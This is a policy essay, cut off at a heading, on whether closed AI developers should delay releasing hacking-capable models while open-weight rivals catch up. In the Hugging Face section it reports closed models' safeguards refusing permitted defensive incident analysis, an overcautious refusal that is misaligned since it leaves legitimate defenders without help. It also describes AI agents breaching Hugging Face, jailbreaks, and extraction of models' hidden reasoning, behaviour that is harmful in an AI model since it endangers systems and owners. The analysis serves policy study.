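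The same work could eventually make open models safer to release. Bernardi and colleagues argue that without adaptation, restricting openness is the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the same model can be too dangerous for one society and acceptable for a better-prepared one. If so, a country that uses the lead to prepare well needs less restraint afterwards.

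### Why a specific warning is worth more than a general one

Toner's buffer runs from when people can clearly forecast a particular ability until that ability is widely available, so it can begin before anyone has built the dangerous model. An earlier forecast lengthens the buffer, as does a later open release. In 2025 she thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Preparation for that danger could have started then without an agreement.

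Bernardi and colleagues point out that early information also makes forecasts more accurate. In their example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. The agencies could not have decided what to fund from a forecast that AI would be dangerous in some unspecified way.

The Hugging Face break-in produced a warning that other organizations can act on. Brockman reports that OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws with account credentials that had leaked online. A hospital that learns this can look for its own leaked passwords, close unused accounts and stop assuming that minor weaknesses are harmless. If it hears only that AI is getting better at hacking, it won't know what to fix first.

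### Why the time before an open release is different

AISI says one reason to measure the gap between closed and open models is that defenders need "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed models can act before open models offer the same hacking skills without the same safeguards. AISI's measurements put the lead at some months, and in July 2026 it concluded from them that defenders had "a short window to prepare".

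OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* identifies two advantages that defenders have while closed models are ahead. They can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers have only open-weight ones. Only the first advantage lasts after an open-weight model catches up.

Neither AISI's argument nor OpenAI's strictly requires a hold, since defenders can also use a closed model that is on general sale. A hold adds something only if attackers could also make good use of the closed model despite its safeguards. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that they mostly won't, because dedicated teams watch closed models and block abuse. He would put the best hacking models on general release, with monitoring, so that far more defenders could use them. His argument is fairly convincing for skilled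 attackers, who can already break into most organisations. It is less convincing for novices, who gain more from a capable model and may be careless about being monitored. OpenAI has been more cautious, and earlier in 2026 began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders.

If a hold is worth having, it is also easiest to arrange during the lead. Clark observes that AI policy relies on a small number of controllable developers, and during the lead only a few companies have the dangerous ability. They can plausibly agree on who gets access first, and an agreement protects each of them from a rival that releases early and ends everyone's head start. After an open release, there is no comparable group to negotiate with. Clark expects the gap between proprietary and widely available models to determine much of the policy debate over the next few years.

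### What has to go right

The lead is useful only if somebody recognises the danger early. Pilz and colleagues warn that abilities can emerge abruptly even while measured performance improves smoothly, so a developer may not know what its model can do until well after training. Brockman admits that OpenAI underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities before the Hugging Face incident. Toner raises a worse possibility, in which a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no lead to use.

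Defenders need access before attackers get it, and a short list of trusted organisations may leave out many of the people who need help. Commey points out that a state agency or criminal group can steal a model's weights, distil it or buy access through an intermediary, while defenders with small budgets often can't. His baseline scenario assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model and ordinary defenders take 1.43, which illustrates how a restriction can delay unlisted defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at. Restriction also keeps the model from opportunists who would never steal one, so Commey does not conclude that companies should simply release it.

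The defence also has to be faster than the lead. Commey writes this condition as

**T_P < min(T_S, τ)**

Here T_P is the time that selected defenders take to get protection working, T_S is the time attackers take to obtain an equivalent model by theft or some other route, and τ is the time until public release. For a lead-only agreement, τ can stand for the arrival of an open-weight equivalent. Commey assumes that defenders finish and attackers succeed at random times, at constant average rates μ and λ. The probability that defenders finish in time is then

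**μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Suppose the lead is four months and λ is Commey's baseline of 0.95 a year. Defenders who need a year on average have about a 25% chance of finishing in time. Doubling the lead to eight months raises the chance to 37%. Halving the defenders' average time to six months, with the lead still at four, raises it to 42%, so with these numbers halving the time helps more than doubling the lead. With the same four-month lead, defenders who need three months on average would have a 65% chance.

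Some defensive work is that quick. Brockman asked one of OpenAI's public models to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. But he owned the site and could let the model change anything. A power company has to update old equipment without cutting off anyone's power, and different people may control its office computers and its industrial machinery.

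Biological attacks look much harder to defend against. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Amodei worried that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He compared that task to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. A lead of a few months might be long enough to buy protective equipment or tighten the screening of DNA orders, but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. The case for a short hold is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology, unless preparation begins years earlier, based on a forecast.

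Finally, somebody has to pay for the defences. Pilz and colleagues doubted that leading developers would build them unprompted, and suggested that governments might have to hire them to do it. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* calls on governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act, and on frontier AI companies to provide significant funding. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, of 3 September 2026, committed $1 billion to subsidised access to the company's cyber models, along with training, technical support and partnerships.

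That is a large sum, though part of it is discounts on OpenAI's own products. A water utility that gets a free list of its security holes still needs people to close them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, lists underfunded maintenance among the cybersecurity problems that have persisted for decades, and a few months of subsidised software will not fix that underfunding.

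### A window without a plan

If nobody prepares, a hold only postpones the harm. Saxe calls restriction "a losing battle" and would put the effort into fixing the ordinary weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as out-of-date software and accounts with too many permissions. That work can start without an agreement between AI companies.

Toner accepts that time alone is not enough. If readers come away thinking that they can relax, she writes, "then I've done it wrong". She thinks each danger calls for several ambitious, large-scale projects. She takes some comfort that state and local governments, startups and established companies can all begin without waiting for a feat of international coordination.

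She also concedes that the plan may fail. A buffer could be too short, or infrastructure too hard to overhaul, and if several new dangers arrived within a few years she would not "particularly like our chances". She claims that preparing during the buffer is a better use of effort than trying to lock models down indefinitely.

This answers the charge that buffers are an excuse for waiting, but an agreement's value still depends on work that the agreement does not itself produce. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. They blame such delays on poor shared understanding, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination. AI companies could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which defenders get a model first, what those defenders will try to fix and who will pay them. OpenAI's open letter addresses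 some of these points, but it sets no deadlines and gives no organisation a specific job.

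## The case that such agreements are empty

Critics of lead-only agreements doubt that even defenders with money and a plan would gain much from one. They often lump several objections together, but very few of these would make an agreement worthless.

### Whether restriction can last

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and first author of the 2024 work on marginal risk, argued in June 2026 that attempts to keep advanced AI out of circulation will probably fail and will give governments a few months at best. He was answering people who believe that Chinese developers keep up only through distillation and would fall behind if American companies shut them out. In his view, American observers underrate how much Chinese companies have improved their own training methods. The main techniques for building a frontier model are also well understood, and outsiders can learn a good deal about a laboratory's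 plans from its job advertisements.

Kapoor compares AI progress to the four-minute mile. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others concentrate on it and soon manage it too. This is a problem for any hold on a model's release that comes with a public warning. When Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, it alerted hospitals and banks, but it also told every rival developer that the skill was within reach.

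He also points out that people can get more out of an existing model without a large training run. They can fine-tune it, let it use more computing power on each problem, or write better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a job in steps. If better scaffolding lets a criminal do with an old open-weight model whatever the new closed model would allow, then withholding the closed model prevents no extra harm. If this version of the argument is right, an agreement is worthless however long the hold lasts. WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that a large group of cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter to the Trump administration, in which they called its export controls on Anthropic's models misguided.

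Evidence from summer 2026 counts against this argument, at least for the hardest kind of hacking. American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in attacking hardened software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, getting the target to run code of the attacker's choosing. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. Better scaffolding might have helped K3, but that is a large gap for scaffolding alone to close.

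The rest of Kapoor's argument implies that a hold's value is small and temporary, which is a much weaker claim than that it has none. Kapoor himself would use the few months to give defenders broad access to AI systems. He adds that the danger of cyberattacks depends on models' absolute capabilities, so an American lead protects nobody unless somebody uses it to find and fix security holes. Toner says much the same about her adaptation buffer, and the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

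People who build the models have accepted for some time that restriction is temporary. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told WIRED in April that people should prepare for Mythos's skills to be "broadly available in 6, 12, 24 months". Anthropic restricted Mythos anyway. A temporary restriction is still worthwhile if people use the delay to prepare.

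*We need a hardware moratorium now* accepts that the lead will run out and concludes that governments should control much more. It calls the lag "a countdown", whether it lasts three months or eighteen, and proposes restrictions on hardware instead. But whether a restriction can last doesn't settle whether a temporary one is useful.

The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, warns in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and political effort away from upgrading cyber infrastructure, while concentrating power in a few companies and agencies. A hold costs the government almost nothing, so it probably wouldn't take much money from those upgrades. The stronger concern is officials' attention, since the same small group of people in Washington would be running the reviews and planning the defences.

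### A developer who never signed sets the date

The signatories to a lead-only agreement choose when a hold begins, but it stops mattering once an outsider releases a comparable model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, customers could use the model through Z.ai's service, and vetted security partners helped test it.

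Z.ai showed more restraint than a sceptic would expect from a company outside the American framework, but it decided on two weeks by itself and could equally have decided on none. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six companies that signed the White House accord, and none of them is Chinese. Amodei conceded in Anthropic's July statement that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part.

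An outsider's release can also come with little warning. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, which it had published only two months earlier, and the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had meant to improve the model's skill at finding flaws and hadn't intended such a large gain in exploiting them. If Z.ai didn't foresee the jump, American companies planning a hold could hardly have foreseen it.

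A developer outside the agreement can make withholding a model useless for limiting one ability but not another. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, it was still well behind Mythos 5, which scored 78%. By then, withholding a model like Mythos 5 would have done little to keep attackers from finding flaws but would still have made exploiting them harder.

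Uncertainty about how long the lead will last lowers the value of a fixed-length hold, because the hold avoids less harm if the lead ends early but no more if the lead lasts longer than the hold. In the earlier example, a four-month hold avoids 8 units of harm for each month that the lead lasts. If the lead is certain to last four months, the hold avoids 32 units. If the lead is equally likely to last one, four or seven months, the average is still four, but the hold is useful for one month in the first case and four months in each of the others, so it avoids 24 units on average. The companies could recover the missing 8 units by promising to hold until an open-weight model catches up, but a competitor would then determine their launch date.

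In this example, the agreement therefore loses perhaps a quarter of its value because an outsider controls the date, and it would lose more if surprise early releases were more likely. It loses all its value only if the outsider releases an equivalent model around when the hold begins.

### Customers who will not wait

Some critics expect restraint to add risk by moving people from closed models to open ones with weaker safeguards. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that closed models alone cannot outcompete Chinese open ones. The open models are often cheaper, and businesses like being able to modify them and keep private data on their own machines. Hedlin is warning the United States against abandoning open models, but the same advantages appeal to a customer who has to wait for a closed one.

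The differences in price and safeguards are large. On a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 scored 60 and cost 68 cents per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and cost $2.34. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 potentially harmful tasks in offensive hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

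CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had more mixed findings on GLM-5.2. The model's safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models did. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. Safeguards on closed models also vary. The Next Web notes that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

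This objection succeeds only if the hold itself drives customers away. A hold delays only the newest closed model, and customers can keep using the previous one. If the hold is shorter than the lead, the new model is still better than any open model when it comes out. Few businesses would rebuild their software over a two-week delay, and many that do switch would have done so anyway because of price. Only repeated holds as long as the lead would remove the closed models' advantage.

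The risk also depends on who switches to open models. A law-abiding insurance company that switches to GLM-5.2 doesn't start writing malware, though its own systems may be more exposed to accidents. The worrying case is a person with bad intentions who would have been caught by a closed model's monitoring but instead uses an open model that nobody monitors.

A small but lasting shift of users to open models could still cancel the benefit of a hold. Suppose the people driven away cause 1 extra unit of harm a month and stay with open models for two years. That is 24 units, three-quarters of the 32 that the four-month hold prevented. At about 1.3 units a month the hold would have no net benefit, and above that it would do net harm. This is possible in principle, but the argument depends heavily on the length of the hold and is weak against a single short one.

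### Defenders who lose the tool

A full hold also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence. Supporters of open models can cite the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face as an example, though it is more relevant to guardrails than to holds.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried frontier models through the developers' commercial services, but the developers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. With AI agents reading the log, they finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and they did not have to send the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, outside the company.

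Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from this that attackers respect no guardrails, so the people they attack need equally powerful tools (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He thinks open-source releases are the fastest way to get such tools to everyone, including small organisations. His business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, agreed that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do.

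Delangue also says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Papadatos's argument is stronger than Delangue's in general. Hugging Face employs AI engineers and has the hardware to run a very large model, and it was using one within days of the attack. Most hospitals could download GLM-5.2 but have neither the hardware to run it nor the staff to set it up. But Delangue is right about Hugging Face, where an open model let defenders keep pace with an automated attack when closed ones wouldn't.

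None of this required a frontier model. AISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills resembled those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and the closed models that refused to help were already on sale. Refusals were a bigger obstacle for Hugging Face's staff than limited model ability, so an agreement to hold back a newer model would have made no difference to their analysis.

Developers can give that permission without publishing weights. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That should prevent similar refusals in a future attack, although a victim may still not want to send stolen passwords to another company's servers. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures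 on hosted models".

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that OpenAI's attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that the company had not yet released. Hugging Face could not have used the unreleased model in defence, and this detail helps the sceptics' case.

How much defenders lose depends on the kind of hold and its length. Under a full four-month hold, every outside defender loses four months of work with the model. Organisations given early access avoid that loss, and a two-week delay sets the others back only two weeks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) instead proposes keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely, and relying on the firms that provide access to catch abuse. Relying on those firms is reasonable for the many customers who rent their models, but it does nothing about the attackers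 a hold is meant to slow down, who run models on private servers.

### What the signatories pay

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales during the only months when the model has no open-weight equal. If that lead is 93 days, Raschka's figure for early December, a thirty-day hold uses up about a third of it. A rival that breaks the agreement can take the company's customers.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to a related problem, slowing development. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to the others. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone.

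An end date that everybody knows makes this worse. In the last month of a hold, a company that releases early has no further cooperation to lose, so it has a strong incentive to release first. Its rivals can predict this and are tempted to leave the agreement a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every month before that. The outsider's control of the date helps here, though, because nobody knows which month is the last.

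Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each gain 1 unit, net of lost sales, for every month in which both hold back. A company that breaks the agreement gains 2 units that month and nothing afterwards, because its rival then releases too. If there is a one-in-four chance each month that an open-weight model ends the agreement, it lasts four months on average, so staying is worth 4 units and leaving is worth 2. If the chance is one in two, the agreement lasts two months on average, and staying is worth no more than leaving. If the average is any shorter, each company does better by leaving at once. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep, as well as less valuable, as open models get closer to the frontier.

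The calculation assumes that companies gain something from holding back. They might avoid heavier regulation or a disaster they would be blamed for. If nearly all the benefit goes to the public, companies will have no commercial reason to stay in the agreement, however long their lead, and it will need government backing.

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised their new position as safety over growth. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, though OpenAI said it would not go public that year. It is hard for a company to tell investors that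 it will hold back its best product for a quarter.

However, the companies lose sales only until an open-weight model catches up, when they can release their own models. A short lead gives them little time to protect the public, but it also limits the sales they lose by trying. They may still permanently lose market position. The company in front has the most to lose, while a signatory a month behind can use the hold to catch up.

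The companies could protect themselves by asking governments to restrict the outsiders too. But in July, four of the accord's six signatories (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia) joined dozens of other companies in a public letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't sign, but that Amodei said he had never advocated a ban.

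## The case for lengthening the lead or including open-weight developers

Some supporters of restraint accept that a lead of a few months may be too short and that a developer outside the agreement can end a hold on releases at any time. They would keep the agreement but try either to make it last longer, by making it harder for open-weight developers to catch up, or to get those developers to hold back too.

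The lead can be lengthened only if it depends on something that companies or governments control. The length of the lead varies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of three months in October 2025, four in May 2026 and, for hacking skills alone, six to seven in October 2026.

### How followers catch up

Most developers of open-weight models have much less computing power than the companies they follow. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined. A follower can make up part of the difference by inventing or copying more efficient methods, or by training on a stronger model's output.

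Epoch AI doubts that companies behind the frontier have an advantage in inventing new methods. Having few chips does push a company to economise, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has produced several clever methods. But testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes a lot of computing power, and the richer companies pay junior researchers about twice as much. Most of the major advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

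Copying is quicker, because researchers change employers and talk to each other, and outsiders can work out a good deal from public hints. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. A hold on release does little to prevent this kind of copying. But leaders copy too, especially from developers who publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new method on launch day might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

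Withholding a model matters much more for distillation, in which the follower sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation "adversarial" when a company takes another's outputs without permission.

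Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a trailing developer reach broad frontier abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, the apparent reduction in computing power was several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Smaller distilled models also performed worse. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Developers still need reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

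Epoch AI adds that frontier companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or to selected customers, which would make it hard for followers to keep up by distilling. A hold could therefore lengthen the lead it depends on. Suppose each month of a hold delays open developers by a fraction δ of a month. A hold of D months then stretches the lead from L to L + δD, and an open model catches up when

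**D = L/(1 − δ)**

With a four-month lead and a δ of 1/4, that happens after 5.3 months. In the earlier example, where a hold prevents 8 units of harm a month, the total harm prevented rises from 32 units to about 43. If δ is 1/2, the lead doubles to eight months and the total rises to 64. If open developers don't need the closed model at all, δ is zero and the hold adds nothing to the lead. For a single hold, δ is probably small, because followers can keep distilling the previous closed model, which may be only a few months older.

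### The evidence on distillation

American companies and officials think distillation matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader in training its own model, while Moonshot concentrated on reasoning and tool use.

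In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

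The agencies recommended that AI companies watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. The altered answers could cause problems for honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake.

OpenAI has mainly tried to protect the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes operators who, from early July, manipulated conversations to make its models repeat this reasoning. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

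OpenAI published a fuller account of its defences on 20 November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those that saw the exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries. Hiding the reasoning should therefore slow the spread of hacking skills at least somewhat. O’Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong, so a measure that lengthens the lead can also make closed models harder for users to supervise.

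Banning accounts seems less effective. OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. But when Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified, other accounts replaced them within hours, and one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to Lawfare, these resellers also serve Chinese students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, who have no legal access to American models. The trade would therefore probably survive even if every AI developer stopped buying.

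Distillation may well also matter less than policymakers in Washington think. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concludes that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree" and credits Moonshot with executing well on data, algorithms and architecture. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said that its changes to K3's design, data and training made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor. If so, one generation of ordinary engineering saved about as much computing power as the low end of Epoch AI's guess for distillation.

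Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, after the agencies' advisory and OpenAI's first report. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, up from 44 for K3, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls the model the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese developers depend entirely on distillation.

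K3.1 Pro is a weak counterexample because it is K3 with a lot of further training, so whatever K3 learned from Fable 5 is still in it. OpenAI announced that it had disrupted the campaign only 23 days before the launch, when any distiller could already have collected months of data, and OpenAI's near-complete protection of reasoning came later, with GPT-6.2 Astra. 佘 also concedes that Chinese developers had been quiet since late July, releasing mostly lighter models, and that many people took this as a sign that Anthropic's tighter defences were working. The next generation of open models will be a better test.

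Nobody seems to have estimated how many months distillation saves followers. The agencies refer to "significantly shorter" development timelines without giving a figure. The closest estimate is Epoch AI's several-fold saving in computing power, and converting that to months requires an assumption about the pace of progress. Suppose the effective computing power behind frontier models grows tenfold a year, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. A threefold saving in computing power then saves log 3/log 10 = 0.48 of a year, or nearly six months, and a twofold saving about three and a half months. With the threefold saving, a follower now four months behind would be almost ten months behind without distillation. If Interconnects is right about K3, the time saved is much less.

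Distillation may also spread dangerous skills less well than ordinary ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so saved Claude answers would contain few examples of them. If so, a closed model's safeguards would lengthen the lead in hacking even without a hold. But K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both improved sharply at hacking after further training by their own developers, so this extra lead may not last.

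Chips may matter more than any of this. Epoch AI thinks computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It doubts that China will narrow the gap with the United States much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit purchases and Chinese factories will struggle to expand quickly. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Frontier companies can also speed up their own research with their best models, including models they withhold from everyone else.

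Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that followers can use the abilities they distil now to develop later models. If that is right, the benefit of stopping distillation early goes beyond the immediate delay.

### What Moonshot and Z.ai held back

Moonshot and Z.ai have both shown some restraint. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. It had also removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general programming.

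On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks. A similar version without the filtering solved 90.5%, and the original K3 had solved 33.3%. Filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A model can apparently learn a lot about hacking from general programming, so this kind of restraint is difficult unless the developer is willing to make the model worse at ordinary work. Someone with enough hardware could also train the downloaded model on the material that was filtered out.

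AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a real limit, but the wrong one for a lead-only agreement. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, but a developer could follow the same rule and publish a model exactly as good at hacking as the closed frontier, which would eliminate the lead. The limit also rises every time a closed company releases a better model.

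Z.ai relied on its two-week delay instead. It wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". In a launch post quoted by SemiAnalysis, it promised that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks". It then published them under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them with almost no conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models best at exploiting flaws and have no end date for that rule.

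A two-week delay adds about half a month to the lead. In the running example, that prevents roughly 4 units of harm if the closed companies also hold back for the extra time. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since anyone could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service. But the delay cost Z.ai very little, because it could sell access from the first day. A longer delay is therefore more plausible for Z.ai than for a closed company, which earns nothing from general customers on a new model while holding it back.

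### Releasing weights in stages

Both companies used a simple form of tiered release, in which a developer shares a model less widely the more dangerous it is. A developer could publish a harmless model at once. A more worrying model might go first to vetted testers, then to customers through the developer's own service, and only later, if ever, to everyone as a download. Publication has to come last because it is the only step nobody can undo.

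*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. It rejects openness for its own sake and commercial pressure as reasons to publish. The proposal is attractive because it doesn't treat all open models alike. Some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others.

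But nobody has agreed on the tiers. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when an advanced model is safe to publish, so one company can freely release what another considers too dangerous. Meta had published its most advanced open models that year without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a shared rule, since it recommends core safety measures before release whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The code is voluntary, though the French developer Mistral has reportedly committed to it.

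Under a tiered scheme, delays like Moonshot's twelve days and Z.ai's two weeks would depend on test results instead of the company's choice. If outside testers found that a model could take over hardened systems, it might stay on the developer's servers until software companies had fixed the flaws it could find. The scheme would lengthen the lead only for dangerous abilities, an advantage over export controls and measures against distillation, which also slow down useful models.

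### Agreements with more signatories

Persuading one open-weight developer to join would not be enough. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks in its hacking test, more than the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot published. An agreement between the closed companies and Moonshot would last only until DeepSeek caught up, and on this measure DeepSeek already had. Artificial Analysis ranks K3.1 Pro above V4.1-Flash, but any such agreement would still last only until the best developer outside it caught up.

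The employees who signed the July 2026 petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, had a similar worry about competition between their own companies, and the same reasoning applies to larger groups of developers. If the closed companies slow down together, they face pressure from open-weight developers, and American developers as a group face pressure from Chinese ones. This is why some people want governments to be the signatories.

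A draft published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, shows how far such an agreement might go. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power developers may use to train a model and prohibit research it considered dangerous. Because the two governments don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

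A limit on training covers open and closed developers equally, so the lead no longer matters much. It also asks far more than delaying releases by a few months, because it would prevent the training of many models that might have been harmless. The institute conceded that the political will for it did not exist. A fixed limit would also need regular tightening because better algorithms let developers do more each year with the same computing power, as Pilz and colleagues had pointed out.

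China has its own reasons to restrict hacking tools. In October it proposed banning exports of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems, according to AsiaOne. If Chinese officials decided that publishing weights counts as an export, the rules could bind Moonshot and Z.ai more firmly than a voluntary promise. A narrow agreement on hacking therefore looks more achievable than a general limit on training.

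### Who gains from restricting Chinese models

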